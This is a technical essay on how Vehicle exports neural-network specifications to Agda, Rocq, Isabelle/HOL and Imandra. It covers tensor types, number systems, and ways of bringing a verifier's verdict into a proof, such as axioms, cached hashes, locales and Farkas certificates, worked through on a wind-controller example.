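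Vehicle's Rocq code relies on MathComp (Mathematical Components), a large library of formalised mathematics. MathComp defines relations such as ≤ as functions that return Booleans. Where Rocq expects a proposition, it treats a Boolean `b` as `b = true`. MathComp also has reflection lemmas, which connect a Boolean to the matching proposition. One proves that the Boolean `a && b` is true exactly when the proposition `a /\ b` holds, so a user can compute with the Boolean and split the proposition into its parts in a proof. The generated code mixes Booleans and propositions freely. In the drug-dosing specification, for example, one definition is an `if` whose condition is a Boolean comparison and whose branches are propositions.

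That comparison is between real numbers, and no algorithm can compare two arbitrary real numbers in finite time. MathComp's real analysis library uses classical axioms to give the comparison a Boolean result. Rocq can't always evaluate that result to true or false, so the user may have to prove which branch of the `if` applies.

Lean is not among Vehicle's four targets, but its `if` accepts a proposition p as long as Lean can find an instance of a type class called `Decidable` for p, which supplies either a proof of p or a proof that p is false. The core library has many such instances. For example, the instance for the order on Booleans decides x ≤ y by deciding whether x implies y. A Lean backend might therefore export every condition as a proposition and leave Lean to find the decision procedure for each `if`. The backend would have to mark helper functions such as `neg` as transparent,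 because Lean doesn't normally unfold definitions during this search.

Conditions in Isabelle/HOL do not have to be sorted into booleans and propositions. Its logic is classical and has one type, `bool`, for all formulas, including quantified ones, so `negBool` and `negProp` would have the same definition. Whether a formula is computable matters only if the user asks Isabelle to generate a program from it. The shared pass still rejects a quantifier inside an `if`, although Isabelle would accept one.

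Imandra's logic is classical too, but every proposition in it is a function that can run and return a Boolean. In the exported car specification, the axiom for ψ takes the readings x as a parameter and returns "safe input implies safe output", which Imandra treats as true for every x. This works because the `forall` is outermost. If the `forall` is inside a negation, as in `neg (forall x . ...)`, making x a parameter would turn "not for all x" into "for every x, not", a much stronger claim than the verifier established. The manual lists quantifiers over infinite sets as fully supported for Imandra, but a user with such a property should read the exported axiom before relying on it.

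### The cost of using only one kind

A compiler could avoid sorting conditions into Booleans and propositions by making them all propositions. But it could not export `step` to Agda as an ordinary function, because the `if` in `step` would have no Boolean to test. The user would have to describe `step` as a relation, "r is positive and the output is 0, or r is not positive and the output is 1", and prove separately that every r has exactly one output. Simple facts would also take more work. Agda can confirm 7/2 ≤ 9/2 by computing a Boolean, but the user has to prove a proposition that has no decision procedure.

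If every condition were a Boolean, the user could not state ψ in Agda, because a `forall` over infinitely many tensors has no Boolean version there. The user could state it in a classical prover, but it would be awkward to use. At each step of the car's induction, the user applies ψ to two readings, supplies proofs that both are in range, and gets back the two inequalities that bound the network's output. This is an ordinary use of a lemma when ψ is built from propositions, but with Booleans the user must first combine the range conditions into one Boolean and then extract the inequalities from the Boolean result.

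Vehicle's mix of Booleans and propositions also creates work for the user when a specification uses the same function in both ways. Suppose `plausible` also appeared in an `if` that replaced out-of-range readings with zero. The exported file would contain a Boolean copy and a propositional copy, and the published method generates nothing to connect them. A proof about the `if` would establish that the Boolean copy returned true, but ψ would need the propositional copy as its hypothesis. The user would have to notice the gap and prove a lemma to connect the two copies, though the lemma would only concern four comparisons.

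## Representing tensors, shapes and numbers

After sorting the conditions, the compiler must translate their types. The car's network takes a `Tensor Real [2]`, and the provers differ in how closely they can match that type. Vehicle has a companion library for each prover, containing definitions, mainly for tensors, that the generated code refers to.

The library needs only a few operations. Vehicle's *Tensors* lists looking up an element, building a tensor from a rule for its elements, element-by-element arithmetic, comparisons, and reductions such as the sum or the largest element. Two tensors must have the same shape to be added. A tensor with an empty shape, `Tensor Real []`, is a single number, because the number of elements is the product of the sizes and an empty product is 1. The compiler stores every number in this form, so the generated files wrap constants in tensors. For example,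 the limit 3.25 becomes `const_t (13 / 4 : R)` in Rocq.

### Shapes in the type: Agda and Rocq

Daggitt and colleagues printed the file that Vehicle generates for the car in each prover, with the name `InputVector` for the type of the two readings. Agda has dependent types, so its version is nearly word for word:

```
InputVector : Set
InputVector = Tensor ℚ (2 ∷ [])

currentSensor : Fin 2
currentSensor = # 0
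```

`Set` marks `InputVector` as a type, in this case the type of tensors with rational elements and the given shape. `[]` is the empty list and `∷` puts an element at the front of a list, so `2 ∷ []` is a shape with one dimension of size 2. `Fin 2` is the type of natural numbers below 2, and `# 0` is the first of them. An index of this type is always within the tensor's bounds, so a lookup always finds an element. Agda's standard library has no tensors, and the companion library supplies a basic definition.

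The Rocq version has the same structure:

```
Parameter R : realType.
Definition InputVector : Type := 'nT[R]_(2%N :: nil).
```

The first line introduces a type of real numbers without defining it. `'nT[R]_(...)` denotes tensors with elements from `R` and the shape given in brackets. `::` and `nil` correspond to Agda's `∷` and `[]`, and `%N` makes Rocq read the 2 as a natural number. The file gives indices such as `currentSensor` the type `'I_2`, MathComp's type of natural numbers below 2.

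MathComp had no tensors either, but it had a mature library of matrices, so Daggitt and colleagues store each tensor as a matrix. The new library supports both kinds of tensor index used in physics, covariant and contravariant, which behave in opposite ways when the coordinate system changes. The number of rows is the product of the sizes of the covariant indices, and the number of columns is the product of the sizes of the contravariant indices. With one covariant index of size 2 and two contravariant indices of sizes 3 and 4, the matrix is 2 × 12. Vehicle uses only contravariant indices, so its matrices always have one row. The car's input is a 1 × 2 matrix, and a colour image of shape 3 × 64 × 64 is a 1 × 12,288 matrix.

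To find an element, the library has to convert a list of indices into a column number. Any numbering works if it gives each list of indices its own column. For example, if the last index changes fastest, element (c, i, j) of the image is in column 4096c + 64i + j, counting from zero. Each colour takes up 64 × 64 = 4096 columns, and each line of pixels takes up 64.

Storing tensors as matrices saves a lot of proof work. The library adds two tensors by adding their matrices, and MathComp already has proofs that matrix addition is associative and commutative. Multiplication needs more care because Vehicle uses the Hadamard product, which multiplies element by element, instead of ordinary matrix multiplication. For example, [2, 3] times [4, 5] is [8, 15]. The library proves that tensors with this product form a ring, an algebraic structure with the usual laws of addition and multiplication. Most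 of these proofs take one line because they reuse a fact about matrices. Every general lemma about rings in MathComp then applies to tensors.

The library also orders tensors element by element. This order is partial because neither [1, 3] nor [2, 2] is at most the other. In MathComp, "less than" means "at most, and not equal", so [1, 2] < [1, 3] is true even though the first elements are equal. The Isabelle and Imandra files use functions with names like `lt_tensor_reduced_real`, which suggests that every element must be strictly smaller. The two meanings are the same for single numbers, and the car's specification compares only those. But if a specification compares whole tensors with `<` in a hypothesis, the Rocq version could cover inputs that the verifier never checked. Comparing the elements one at a time avoids this problem.

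Daggitt and colleagues designed the library to be general enough to include in MathComp, and MathComp's maintainers have since merged it. People who work with tensors in Rocq can therefore use it without Vehicle, but the files that Vehicle 0.23 generates still import Vehicle's own copy.

A Lean backend could also build on existing tensor types. The Lean community's *Basic properties of holors* describes `Holor α ds`, a type of arrays with elements from `α` and shape `ds`. The tensor type in LeanDojo's *Tensors Shapes and DTypes* likewise includes the kind of number and the shape.

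### Shapes outside the type: Isabelle/HOL and Imandra

In Isabelle/HOL, a type can have another type as a parameter, but not a value such as 2. The prover already had a tensor library, which Bentkamp (2024) wrote in *Expressiveness of Deep Learning* to formalise a proof that deep networks have an advantage over shallow ones. He defines a tensor as a list of dimensions and a list of values whose length must be the product of the dimensions. All tensors of real numbers therefore have the same type, `real tensor`, whatever their shape.

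*Theory Tensor*, by Bentkamp, stores a tensor's values as a list in a fixed order and uses that order to look up an element. Indices start at 0. For a tensor with shape [2, 3] and values a, b, c, d, e, f, the lookup function finds element (1, 2) by splitting the list into blocks of 3 and taking block 1, which is d, e, f. It then takes element 2 of that block, which is f.

To keep the shape of a network's input, Vehicle generates a new type for it, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

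```
typedef InputVector = "{ a :: real tensor. dims a = [2] }"
  using dims_tensor_from_lookup by blast
```

A `typedef` makes a new type from some of the members of an existing one. The expression in braces is the set of all real tensors `a` whose list of dimensions is [2]. The generated file abbreviates `real` to `R`, so the type of all real tensors appears as `R tensor`.

Isabelle's logic requires every type to have at least one member, so the last line proves that the set isn't empty. One of Bentkamp's functions builds a tensor from a shape and a rule that gives a value for each position, and the lemma `dims_tensor_from_lookup` states that the result has the requested shape. Any rule works, including one that gives zero everywhere, so a tensor of shape [2] exists. The automatic tactic `blast` completes the proof. The same line works for any shape, so the compiler can print it each time.

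The output type, `OutputVector`, is defined similarly, with shape `[1]`. If the network had the type `real tensor ⇒ real tensor`, a user could not tell from it that the output has an element 0.

However, existing operations on `R tensor` values, such as addition, don't accept new types like `InputVector` without a conversion, and writing out every conversion makes formulas hard to read. Isabelle can insert conversions automatically, as coercions, but it doesn't allow coercions to form a cycle. Vehicle therefore can't declare coercions in both directions between `InputVector` and `R tensor`.

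Daggitt and colleagues solve this with a third type, `FlexTensor`, which is a copy of the tensor type. Every library function accepts tensors and returns a `FlexTensor`, so all coercions can go in one direction:

`FlexTensor` → `InputVector` → `R tensor`

Isabelle can also coerce a `FlexTensor` directly to an `R tensor`. In the function that scales the readings, for example, Isabelle converts the input `x` to an `R tensor` so that the lookup function accepts it. The lookup returns a `FlexTensor`, which Isabelle converts to an `R tensor` for the addition, and so on. The last function also returns a `FlexTensor`, which Isabelle converts to the `InputVector` that the network expects, and no `R tensor` ever has to be converted to another type.

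The coercion from `FlexTensor` to `InputVector` returns the same tensor with the new type if its dimensions are [2], and `undefined` otherwise. Vehicle also generates a lemma for each type that simplifies these conversions when the shape and values are explicit.

Imandra has no dependent types either, and its translation is the simplest. The first line below is from the companion library and the other two are from the generated file:

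```
type 'a tensor = { dims : int list; vec : 'a list }

type input_vector  = real Tensor.tensor
type output_vector = real Tensor.tensor
```

A tensor here is a record with a list of dimensions and a list of values, where `'a` is the type of the values. `input_vector` and `output_vector` are two names for the same type, and neither includes a size. Even a record with dimensions [2] and three values has this type. The library provides validity predicates to exclude such records, and any proof that relies on a tensor being well formed must show that it satisfies them. The controller's type also doesn't specify that the controller returns exactly one number, so a user whose proof needs this fact may have to add it as an assumption.

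The rest of a system proof may not involve tensors. In his talk, Daggitt gave the controller the type ℚ → ℚ → ℚ, a function from two rational numbers to one. Users can connect such a model to the exported file with a short function that packs two readings into a tensor, applies the network and looks up element 0 of the result.

### Adding tensors of different shapes

Suppose someone forgets the lookup and writes `r + controller (scale r)`, which adds a tensor of shape [1] to one of shape [2]. PyTorch would accept this and add the single output to both readings, so people used to PyTorch could easily make the mistake. Vehicle's type checker rejects the expression before it reaches a prover.

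If the hand-written part of a system proof adds two tensors of different shapes, only some provers report the mistake immediately. Agda's addition takes two tensors of the same type, and `Tensor ℚ (2 ∷ [])` and `Tensor ℚ (1 ∷ [])` are different types, so Agda reports an error as soon as it checks the line. Rocq does too, for the same reason. Isabelle accepts the line. It converts both tensors to `R tensor`, and Bentkamp's addition returns `undefined` because their dimensions differ. Imandra also accepts the line, because the two tensors already have the same type. In Isabelle and Imandra, the user may only discover the mistake when a later step of the proof fails.

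`undefined` is an ordinary tensor in Isabelle, but the logic provides no information about its shape or values. Bentkamp proves that A + B = B + A for all tensors, because both sides are `undefined` if the shapes differ, but his proof that (A + B) + C = A + (B + C) requires all three to have the same shape. If A has shape [2] and B and C have shape [3], the right-hand side is `undefined`. The left-hand side is `undefined + C`, which would be a normal sum if the unknown tensor had shape [3], so the two sides cannot be proved equal. Rearranging a sum of tensors in Isabelle therefore requires the user to supply facts about their shapes, which Rocq gets from the types.

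Dependent types cause their own difficulty when a size is not a fixed number. Vehicle allows types such as `Tensor Real [2 + d]`. Agda and Rocq compare types by computing, which can't turn `2 + d` into `d + 2` when `d` is unknown. The user has to prove the two equal and use the proof to convert between the types. The car's specification has only fixed sizes, so this problem doesn't arise.

Vehicle's type checker guarantees that shapes match in the statements exported to all four provers, and Agda and Rocq check the shapes again. If a compiler bug produced an addition with mismatched shapes, Agda and Rocq would reject the file, but Isabelle and Imandra would load it, leaving the user with an assumption about the network that no longer expressed ψ.

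No type checker can detect wrong arithmetic on tensors of the right shape, and the Rocq file for the car seems to contain an example. In the version that Daggitt and colleagues printed, the scaling of each reading is

```
x^^i + const_t (4 : R) / const_t (8 : R)
```

where `x^^i` is element i of `x`. Division comes before addition, so Rocq reads this as x + 4/8, but the specification has (x + 4)/8. The Agda and Imandra files group the terms correctly. A reading of 0 gives 0.5 either way, but 3.25 gives 3.75 when it should give 0.90625. As printed, the axiom for ψ is about how the network behaves on inputs from −2.75 to 3.75, while the verifier only examined inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. The brackets may have gone missing when the paper was prepared. Still, before relying on an exported file, it is worth working out its arithmetic for a few known values, and not only for zero.

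### Rationals and reals

Vehicle's own type of numbers is now `Real`, though an earlier edition of the Vehicle manual had `Rat`, for rational numbers. The provers receive different kinds of number, which affects what a user can do with them:

| Target | Numbers | Exact calculation | Exponentials and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | rationals | yes | no |
| Rocq, by default | any type that satisfies MathComp's interface for the reals | by proof only | yes |
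| Rocq with the `-r` option | the standard library's reals | by proof, with tools for numerical bounds | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | the reals of its main library | by proof, automatic for fractions | yes |
| Imandra | reals, treated as a real closed field | yes, for algebraic numbers | not in its standard libraries |

Vehicle exports real numbers to Agda as rationals because Agda's standard library has no standard version of the reals. The limit 3.25 appears as `ℤ.+ 13 ℚ./ 4`, the integer +13 divided by 4, in the file in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*.

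Rational numbers are enough to describe a ReLU network. Its weights are floating-point numbers, which are rational because each is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. Multiplication, addition and ReLU all turn rationals into rationals, so rational inputs give a rational output when the arithmetic is exact. A function from pairs of rationals to rationals can therefore describe a network with two inputs and one output, though it doesn't model rounding in the deployed network.

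This fails for tanh, another common nonlinear function. For example, tanh(1) is (e² − 1)/(e² + 1), about 0.76, which is irrational. A network with tanh layers will usually have irrational outputs even for rational inputs, so it isn't a function from rationals to rationals, and the exported file would describe a function that doesn't exist. Daggitt and colleagues therefore claim that the Agda translation is sound only for networks without transcendental operations such as tanh.

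Replacing real numbers with rationals also affects quantifiers. The verifier proves a `forall` for every real input, while the claim passed to Agda covers only rational inputs, so it is weaker and therefore harmless. An `exists` becomes stronger, because the example now has to be rational. The stronger claim still holds for a ReLU network with a linear specification. The inputs fall into finitely many regions, the network is linear in each region, and a set of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has a rational solution whenever it has a real one. With a non-linear specification, the stronger claim could be false. For example, "There is an x such that x² = 2" is true of the reals, but Agda can prove it false of the rationals, so a file that asserted it would be contradictory. This can't happen through the verifier yet, because the existing solvers for non-linear specifications don't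 support VNN-LIB 2.0.

In Agda, the system theorem Φ also covers only rationals, so it applies to a wind shift of 0.7 but not one of √2/2. We can close this gap with an argument outside the prover. After any fixed number of steps, the car's position depends continuously on the wind shifts and sensor errors, and permitted rational values can come as close as we like to any permitted real ones. Since |y| ≤ 3 holds for all the rational values, it also holds for the real ones.

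In return, Agda can calculate with the numbers. If the user replaces the opaque network with a simple controller such as q − 2p, Agda can run the model on a list of wind shifts and compute the car's exact position, which helps find mistakes in the model.

Imandra can also calculate, with a larger set of numbers called the real algebraic numbers. These are the real roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, and they include √2 but not e or π. A real closed field is an ordered field in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root, and the real algebraic numbers are the smallest one. The reals are another, and any statement built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers over numbers has the same truth value in both, so Imandra can reason about the reals and calculate with algebraic numbers. This suits a system with squared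 speeds and distances. Daggitt and colleagues note, however, that Imandra's standard libraries have no limits, derivatives or exponentials.

Isabelle and Rocq both provide real numbers. Isabelle has a standard type `real`, and the generated file refers to it directly. Rocq's default, `Parameter R : realType`, leaves the choice of real numbers open, so the user's proofs can rely only on the properties in MathComp's interface and hold for any type that has them. However, Rocq then has no definition with which to evaluate anything in `R`. If a project has two networks with separate specification files, each exported file declares its own `R`. Rocq treats these as different types, so the outputs of the two networks can't be added. Putting both networks in one specification avoids this.

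The `-r` option makes every file use the type of reals from Rocq's standard library. Daggitt and colleagues call these the constructive reals. The library defines them constructively, but comparisons between them still rely on classical axioms. The main reason to choose this type is to use CoqInterval, which proves numerical bounds on expressions with exponentials and logarithms and works only with these reals. The generated file also imports a proof that these reals satisfy MathComp's interface, so MathComp's theorems about derivatives and limits remain available.

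Vehicle supports `exp` and `log` only for training, so an author who needs an exponential in a specification has to replace it with fractions just below and just above it. In the drug-dosing specification, for instance, one exponential is about 0.32274, and the exported Rocq file has the fractions 3227/10000 (0.3227) and 807/2500 (0.3228). The verifier and the network's specification use only the fractions, and CoqInterval proves that the exponential lies between them.

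Vehicle describes `exp` as "not supported but easy to add" for all four provers. That is plausible for Rocq and Isabelle, which already have the function. It looks optimistic for Agda, because e is not a rational number and the companion library would first need a type of reals.

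## Bringing the verifier's result into the proof

The exported file for the car gives the controller a type and states ψ under the name `safe`, but nothing in the file proves `safe`. The evidence for it is Marabou's report that two queries are unsatisfiable, and a proof assistant has no rule that turns another program's report into a theorem. The report can enter the proof in four ways:

- as an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof;
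- as a lemma proved by a macro or tactic, a small program that runs while the prover checks the file and looks up the verifier's stored verdict;
- as an assumption of a locale, which in Isabelle is a named context with fixed parameters and assumptions;
- as a certificate, evidence that a program simpler than the verifier can check.

The choice matters most when the verifier's result is wrong. Suppose a retrained network violates ψ at a current reading of 3 metres, but a bug makes Marabou report both queries unsatisfiable.

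| Method | Where Vehicle offers it | What the computer checks | Effect of the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom | Agda, Rocq, Imandra | nothing | the prover accepts Φ, though the real car may leave the road |
| Lemma with a stored verdict | Agda, Rocq | that the network file is the one Marabou examined | the same |
| Locale assumption | Isabelle | nothing | the theorem is true but doesn't apply to this network |
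| Certificate | nowhere yet | the verifier's reasoning | the check fails, so there is no proof |

### Axioms

In Rocq, the last line of the car's file is

```
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

and Imandra's version is nearly the same. The user can then apply `safe` to a pair of readings like any proved lemma. According to Vehicle's export page, every property becomes an axiom of this kind if the user doesn't supply a record of the verification. The file can therefore contain an axiom about a network that nobody has verified, or even trained. Early in a project this is useful, because an engineer can find out whether ψ is strong enough to prove Φ before spending time on training. Later it is a trap, since an axiom with a verdict behind it looks exactly like one without.

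A false axiom can do more than support one false theorem. If it contradicts something the prover can already prove, every statement becomes provable, including 0 = 1. This can't happen in the car's file, however badly the real network behaves, because the controller is opaque and at least one function satisfies ψ. That function is q − 2p, or 8x1 − 16x0 + 4 in the scaled inputs. Nothing in the file rules out that the controller is this function, so `safe` can't contradict anything else there. After the wrong verdict, Rocq would accept a proof that the car stays on the road, but the user's other theorems would be unaffected.

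This protection lasts only while the network has no definition. If the user later adds the trained parameters to the file, perhaps to run simulations, the prover can calculate the output at the reading where the network fails, and the result contradicts the axiom. Axioms about ordinary constants have no such protection. The drug-dosing file that Daggitt and colleagues print defines a constant `Ka`, the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, as 9/2, and then declares 0 < `Ka` as an axiom. The axiom is true, and Rocq could have proved it by arithmetic. But if someone exported the specification with `Ka` set to −1 and without a record of the verification, the axiom would amount to 0 < −1, and the theorem that no patient gets an overdose would follow immediately. Such axioms are worth replacing with proved lemmas.

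A specification that no function can satisfy also leads to a contradiction. A typo could produce one, such as "the output is below 1 and above 2". A working verifier would refute it immediately, but an export without a verification record would include it. The user can guard against this by proving that some simple function satisfies ψ. This takes little preparation in Isabelle because the exported definitions take the controller as an argument, so the user can substitute 8x1 − 16x0 + 4 for it.

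### Looking up a stored verdict

An axiom has no link to the network file, so a proof that relies on it still goes through after the network is retrained. A tactic could instead run the verifier whenever the prover checks the proof file, but Daggitt (2026) said in his talk that a design of this kind, with the network encoded as a function in the prover, doesn't work in practice. The size of the networks is one difficulty, and verification time is another. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* warns that verification can take hours or days, while people who work in a prover recheck their files constantly.

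Vehicle therefore runs the verifier once and saves the outcome in a verification cache. For the car, the sequence of commands is:

```
vehicle verify   -v Marabou -s car.vcl -n controller:car.onnx -c car-cache
vehicle export   -t Agda -c car-cache -o CarSpec.agda
vehicle validate --cache=car-cache
```

According to the 2023 edition of the manual, the cache then contained the text of the specification, its verification status, the values of the parameters, and the location and hash of each network and dataset. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single parameter of the network almost certainly changes the hash, so `vehicle validate` can detect a different network in seconds by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the stored one, without running Marabou again. The cache was originally a separate file. Since version 0.9.0, according to the change log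 reproduced by the software-security company Safety CLI, the folder of generated queries has served as the cache, and Vehicle also saves any counterexamples there.

The export command generates the prover's file from the cache, so later edits to the specification on disk don't affect it. The cache also has to contain the parameter values, because a verdict applies only to the patient whose constants the verifier was given. In Daggitt and colleagues' drug-dosing example, the verifier command in the text sets the absorption rate to 3.5 and the elimination rate to 4.5, but the exported file in the appendix reverses the two values. The approximated exponentials in the file fit the exported values, so the misprint is probably in the command. Still, a reader would need the cache to confirm that the verifier's result and the proof are about the same patient.

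In Agda, the connection to the cache is a macro called `checkSpecification`:

```
abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record
    { cache = "examples/windController/verificationResult" }
```

When Agda reaches this definition, the macro runs `vehicle validate`. If the hashes match and the status is "verified", Agda accepts `safe`. Otherwise, it reports an error. The file must begin with the option `--allow-exec`, which lets macros run other programs. The keyword `abstract` hides the definition, so the rest of the project can use only its statement.

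This arrangement can miss a changed network. Agda calls the macro only when it first checks the generated module or when the module's text changes, and the network isn't part of that text. An engineer can therefore replace `car.onnx` during a session and see no error. Vehicle's manual describes this limitation and refers to a proposed fix to Agda. Agda also saves the results of checking in interface files, so it is safer to delete these and recheck the whole project before a release. Running `vehicle validate` as a separate step in the build script also works, including for projects in any other prover. Vehicle's Python library has a function for calling this command from a script.

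Rocq has a similar mechanism, but not every exported file uses it. The car's file, generated by Vehicle 0.23, contains the axiom shown above. The drug-dosing file, from a development version shortly after 0.23, also contains axioms, even though the export command named a cache. By June 2026, the manual described exports in which each property becomes a lemma if there is a cache and remains an axiom otherwise. The companion library's `vehicle_validate` tactic proves each lemma by running `vehicle validate`. The newest numbered release in Vehicle's documentation index, 0.25.1, is also from June 2026. Anyone with an older Rocq export can regenerate it with a cache and check for the word `Lemma`.

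Rocq stores checked files in compiled form, and build tools usually recompile a file only when its source changes. A build script should therefore list the network and the cache as dependencies of the exported file. Otherwise a retrained network can go undetected here too.

A stored verdict contains no proof, so the tactic must still rely on something that Rocq accepts without proof. The user can find out what by running `Print Assumptions` on the final theorem, which lists every axiom and undefined object the theorem depends on. This approach is safer than a plain axiom because the lemma is available only while the file on disk is the one the verifier examined. If Marabou was wrong about that file, the hash still matches and Rocq accepts the false lemma.

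The check also depends little on what the lemma states. The Agda macro receives only the location of the cache, and neither the manual nor the paper describes a comparison between the exported statement and the specification that the verifier checked. If there is no such comparison, a user could change the limit 13/4 to 4 in the Agda file and the macro would still accept it. A comment at the top of each generated file warns against editing it by hand, which is worth heeding. A hash does not protect against fraud either, because anyone who can edit the cache can write both a new hash and the word "verified".

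### Locale assumptions

In Isabelle, Vehicle puts the network and its property into a locale:

```
locale WindControllerSpec =
  fixes controller :: "InputVector ⇒ OutputVector"
  assumes safe: "∀x. safeInput controller x ⟶ safeOutput controller x"
```

Inside the locale, the user has a controller and can use `safe` like any other fact. Outside it, Isabelle adds the assumption to each theorem, so a proof of Φ becomes "for every controller, if ψ holds for it, then Φ holds for the system that contains it". A person has to prove this statement when splitting the proof, and Isabelle establishes it without any new axiom. Daggitt and colleagues chose locales because an exported axiom would apply everywhere in the user's theory.

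A wrong verdict can't make this theorem false. The retrained network from the start of this section doesn't satisfy ψ, so the theorem doesn't apply to the car that uses it. If no function satisfies ψ, the theorem is vacuously true and therefore useless, but the rest of the theory is unaffected.

The drawback is that Isabelle never proves that the real car is safe. Someone has to combine "ψ implies Φ" with Marabou's report that ψ holds outside the prover, and check that both concern the same ψ and the same network. Isabelle files have no connection to the cache, so the manual makes the user responsible for keeping the exported theory consistent with the Vehicle specification. Imandra has no connection to the cache either, and its export uses an axiom, so the user gets neither the hash check nor a theorem that states its assumption.

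This approach also works in Agda, whose modules can take parameters, and in Rocq, where a section can declare a function and a hypothesis about it. A user of either prover can prove the whole system theorem for an arbitrary controller with ψ as a hypothesis, and use the exported `safe` only in the last line, to apply the theorem to the actual network. The proof for an arbitrary controller then stays valid even if `safe` turns out to be false.

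### The trusted base

With an axiom, a cached verdict or a locale assumption, the safety of the real car depends on software that no prover has checked. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their approach adds the Vehicle compiler to the trusted base, the collection of things that must be correct for the theorem to hold of the real system. For the car, the software and files in it are:

- the core of the proof assistant, with any axioms in its libraries;
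- Vehicle, which turns one specification into both the queries and the prover's file;
- the companion library's definitions, for instance of what it means to look up an element or compare two tensors;
- Marabou, including its reading of the ONNX file and its arithmetic;
- the cache, and the scripts that call `vehicle validate`;
- whatever turns the ONNX file into the controller that runs in the car.

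Vehicle is a large item. The part that connects it to training and verification tools has 60,000 lines of Haskell, though much of that code is for training and doesn't affect the proof. The last item is easy to forget because the hash covers only the ONNX file. Daggitt and colleagues mention that engineers often deploy controllers on custom chips, and converting a network for a chip can change how it behaves.

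The cache should perhaps also record the verifier's version. The 2023 list of its contents doesn't include it, so someone who learns of a bug in one release of Marabou may not be able to tell from the cache which projects to verify again. Because ONNX operations can change between versions, Roy and colleagues ask people to record the versions of ONNX and the query language for every verification task, and note that people sometimes leave these out. The ONNX file identifies its own version, so the hash at least fixes the ONNX version.

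Daggitt and colleagues argue that Vehicle and a prover are unlikely to interpret a specification differently, because Vehicle's language is small and the compiler simplifies each specification before exporting it. There is some reason for caution, because the scaling in the car's Rocq file is printed as x + 4/8, without the brackets it needs. Whether the exporter or the typesetting lost the brackets, we can ask which method of importing the verdict would have exposed the error.

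An axiom wouldn't expose the error, because Rocq can't compare the inputs that `safe` covers with those that Marabou examined. `vehicle_validate` wouldn't expose it either, since the network file hasn't changed. A locale would contain the wrong assumption, and nobody would notice until they tried to prove it for a real network. A certificate would expose the error at that point, because the printed version of `safe` also covers an input of 3.75, and a proof about inputs up to 0.90625 can't establish anything about that input.

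Whether the system proof exposes the error depends on how the user models the car's software. If the user writes the correct scaling by hand, they will find that `safe` doesn't fit the proof because it uses a different scaling. But if they save effort by calling the exported `normalise` function, the proof will succeed and they won't notice that the software they modelled adds half a metre to every reading before passing it to the network.

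A lemma can catch this automatically. It states that whenever a reading is between −3.25 and 3.25, its scaled value is between 0.09375 and 0.90625, the limits in Marabou's query. The proof takes a line or two of arithmetic with the correct formula, but the printed formula makes the lemma false, so Rocq will reject any attempt to prove it. Unlike a calculation on paper, the lemma is checked again every time someone generates the file.

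### What a certificate contains

When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A verdict of "unsatisfiable" is harder to check because it means that none of infinitely many inputs satisfies the query. For ReLU networks with linear specifications, though, a verifier can give compact evidence based on Farkas' lemma. According to the lemma, if a set of linear inequalities and equations has no solution, they can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added so that every variable cancels and a false statement remains, such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers for inequalities can't be negative, but those for equations can be any number.

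Here is a certificate for a made-up car controller, small enough to check by hand. It computes the ideal steering correction plus a small error r:

y0 = 8x1 − 16x0 + 4 + r, where r = ReLU(2x0 − 1)

The second of the car's queries asks for inputs in the permitted range with −16x0 + 8x1 − y0 ≤ −5.25. Adding the network's equation, in the form y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 − r = 4, leaves −r ≤ −1.25, so the error would have to be at least 1.25. The ReLU isn't linear, so the proof now splits into its two cases:

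- If 2x0 − 1 is negative or zero, then r = 0. Adding this equation gives 0 ≤ −1.25, which is false.
- If 2x0 − 1 is positive or zero, then r − 2x0 = −1. Adding this gives −2x0 ≤ −2.25. The query also requires x0 ≤ 0.90625, and adding twice that inequality gives 0 ≤ −0.4375, which is false.

The query therefore has no solution. The certificate records the split and the multipliers for each case, which are 1, 1, 1 for the first and 1, 1, 1, 2 for the second. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are as claimed. It needs no search strategy and none of the optimisations that make a verifier fast but hard to get right. The first query needs no split, because subtracting the equation from it gives r ≤ −1.25, which contradicts r ≥ 0.

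For a real network, the certificate is a tree with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. In the worst case, n ReLUs produce 2ⁿ branches. Verifiers avoid most of them by calculating bounds that show a ReLU can only be in one case, but the certificate must then include multipliers that justify those bounds too. Case splitting is not enough for networks with tanh layers, because it never makes tanh linear.

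A checker may have bugs of its own. To rule them out, one can prove in a proof assistant that if the checker accepts a certificate for a query, no input and output satisfy that query. Daggitt and colleagues point to a checker that Desmartin and colleagues wrote and verified in Imandra in 2025. It can import proofs from Marabou. Vehicle doesn't use this checker yet, and Daggitt and colleagues list connecting the two as future work.

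A certificate shows that certain equations and inequalities have no common solution, but someone must also establish that these equations describe the network in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues cite the lack of a formal meaning for queries as one thing that has held certificates back. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives queries a formal meaning, but it does not do the same for ONNX operations.

### Discharging the locale's assumption

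Isabelle's locales are a natural place for certificates, as Daggitt and colleagues note. A user can instantiate a locale by supplying a particular function and a proof that the function meets the assumptions. Isabelle then restates every theorem from the locale for that function, without the condition. For the car, the user would write something like this:

```
interpretation car: WindControllerSpec trained_controller
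  by unfold_locales (rule trained_controller_safe)
```

These two lines leave out most of the work. `trained_controller` must be an Isabelle function with the network's actual parameters, so someone has to translate the ONNX file into Isabelle, and that translation becomes part of the trusted base. `trained_controller_safe` must be a proved theorem that this function satisfies ψ exactly as the locale states it.

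To get that theorem from certificates, Isabelle needs its own checker, proved correct in Isabelle. It can't use the correctness theorem for Imandra's checker, because that was proved in another prover, and importing only the checker's answer would mean trusting an outside program again. Isabelle must also run its own checker on the certificates for both queries. It can do this through logical steps that its core verifies, which is slow, or by generating a program and running it, which is much faster but requires trusting the code generator too.

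The remaining step is to derive ψ from the fact that neither query has a solution. This reverses the compiler's steps, going from the scaled inputs back to readings in metres, and for the car it takes only a little algebra. It is worth doing because it removes the compiler, as well as the verifier, from the trusted base. If Vehicle had written a wrong number into a query, the derivation would fail. The compiler would then only help find the proof, so a bug in it could waste the user's time but couldn't produce a false theorem.

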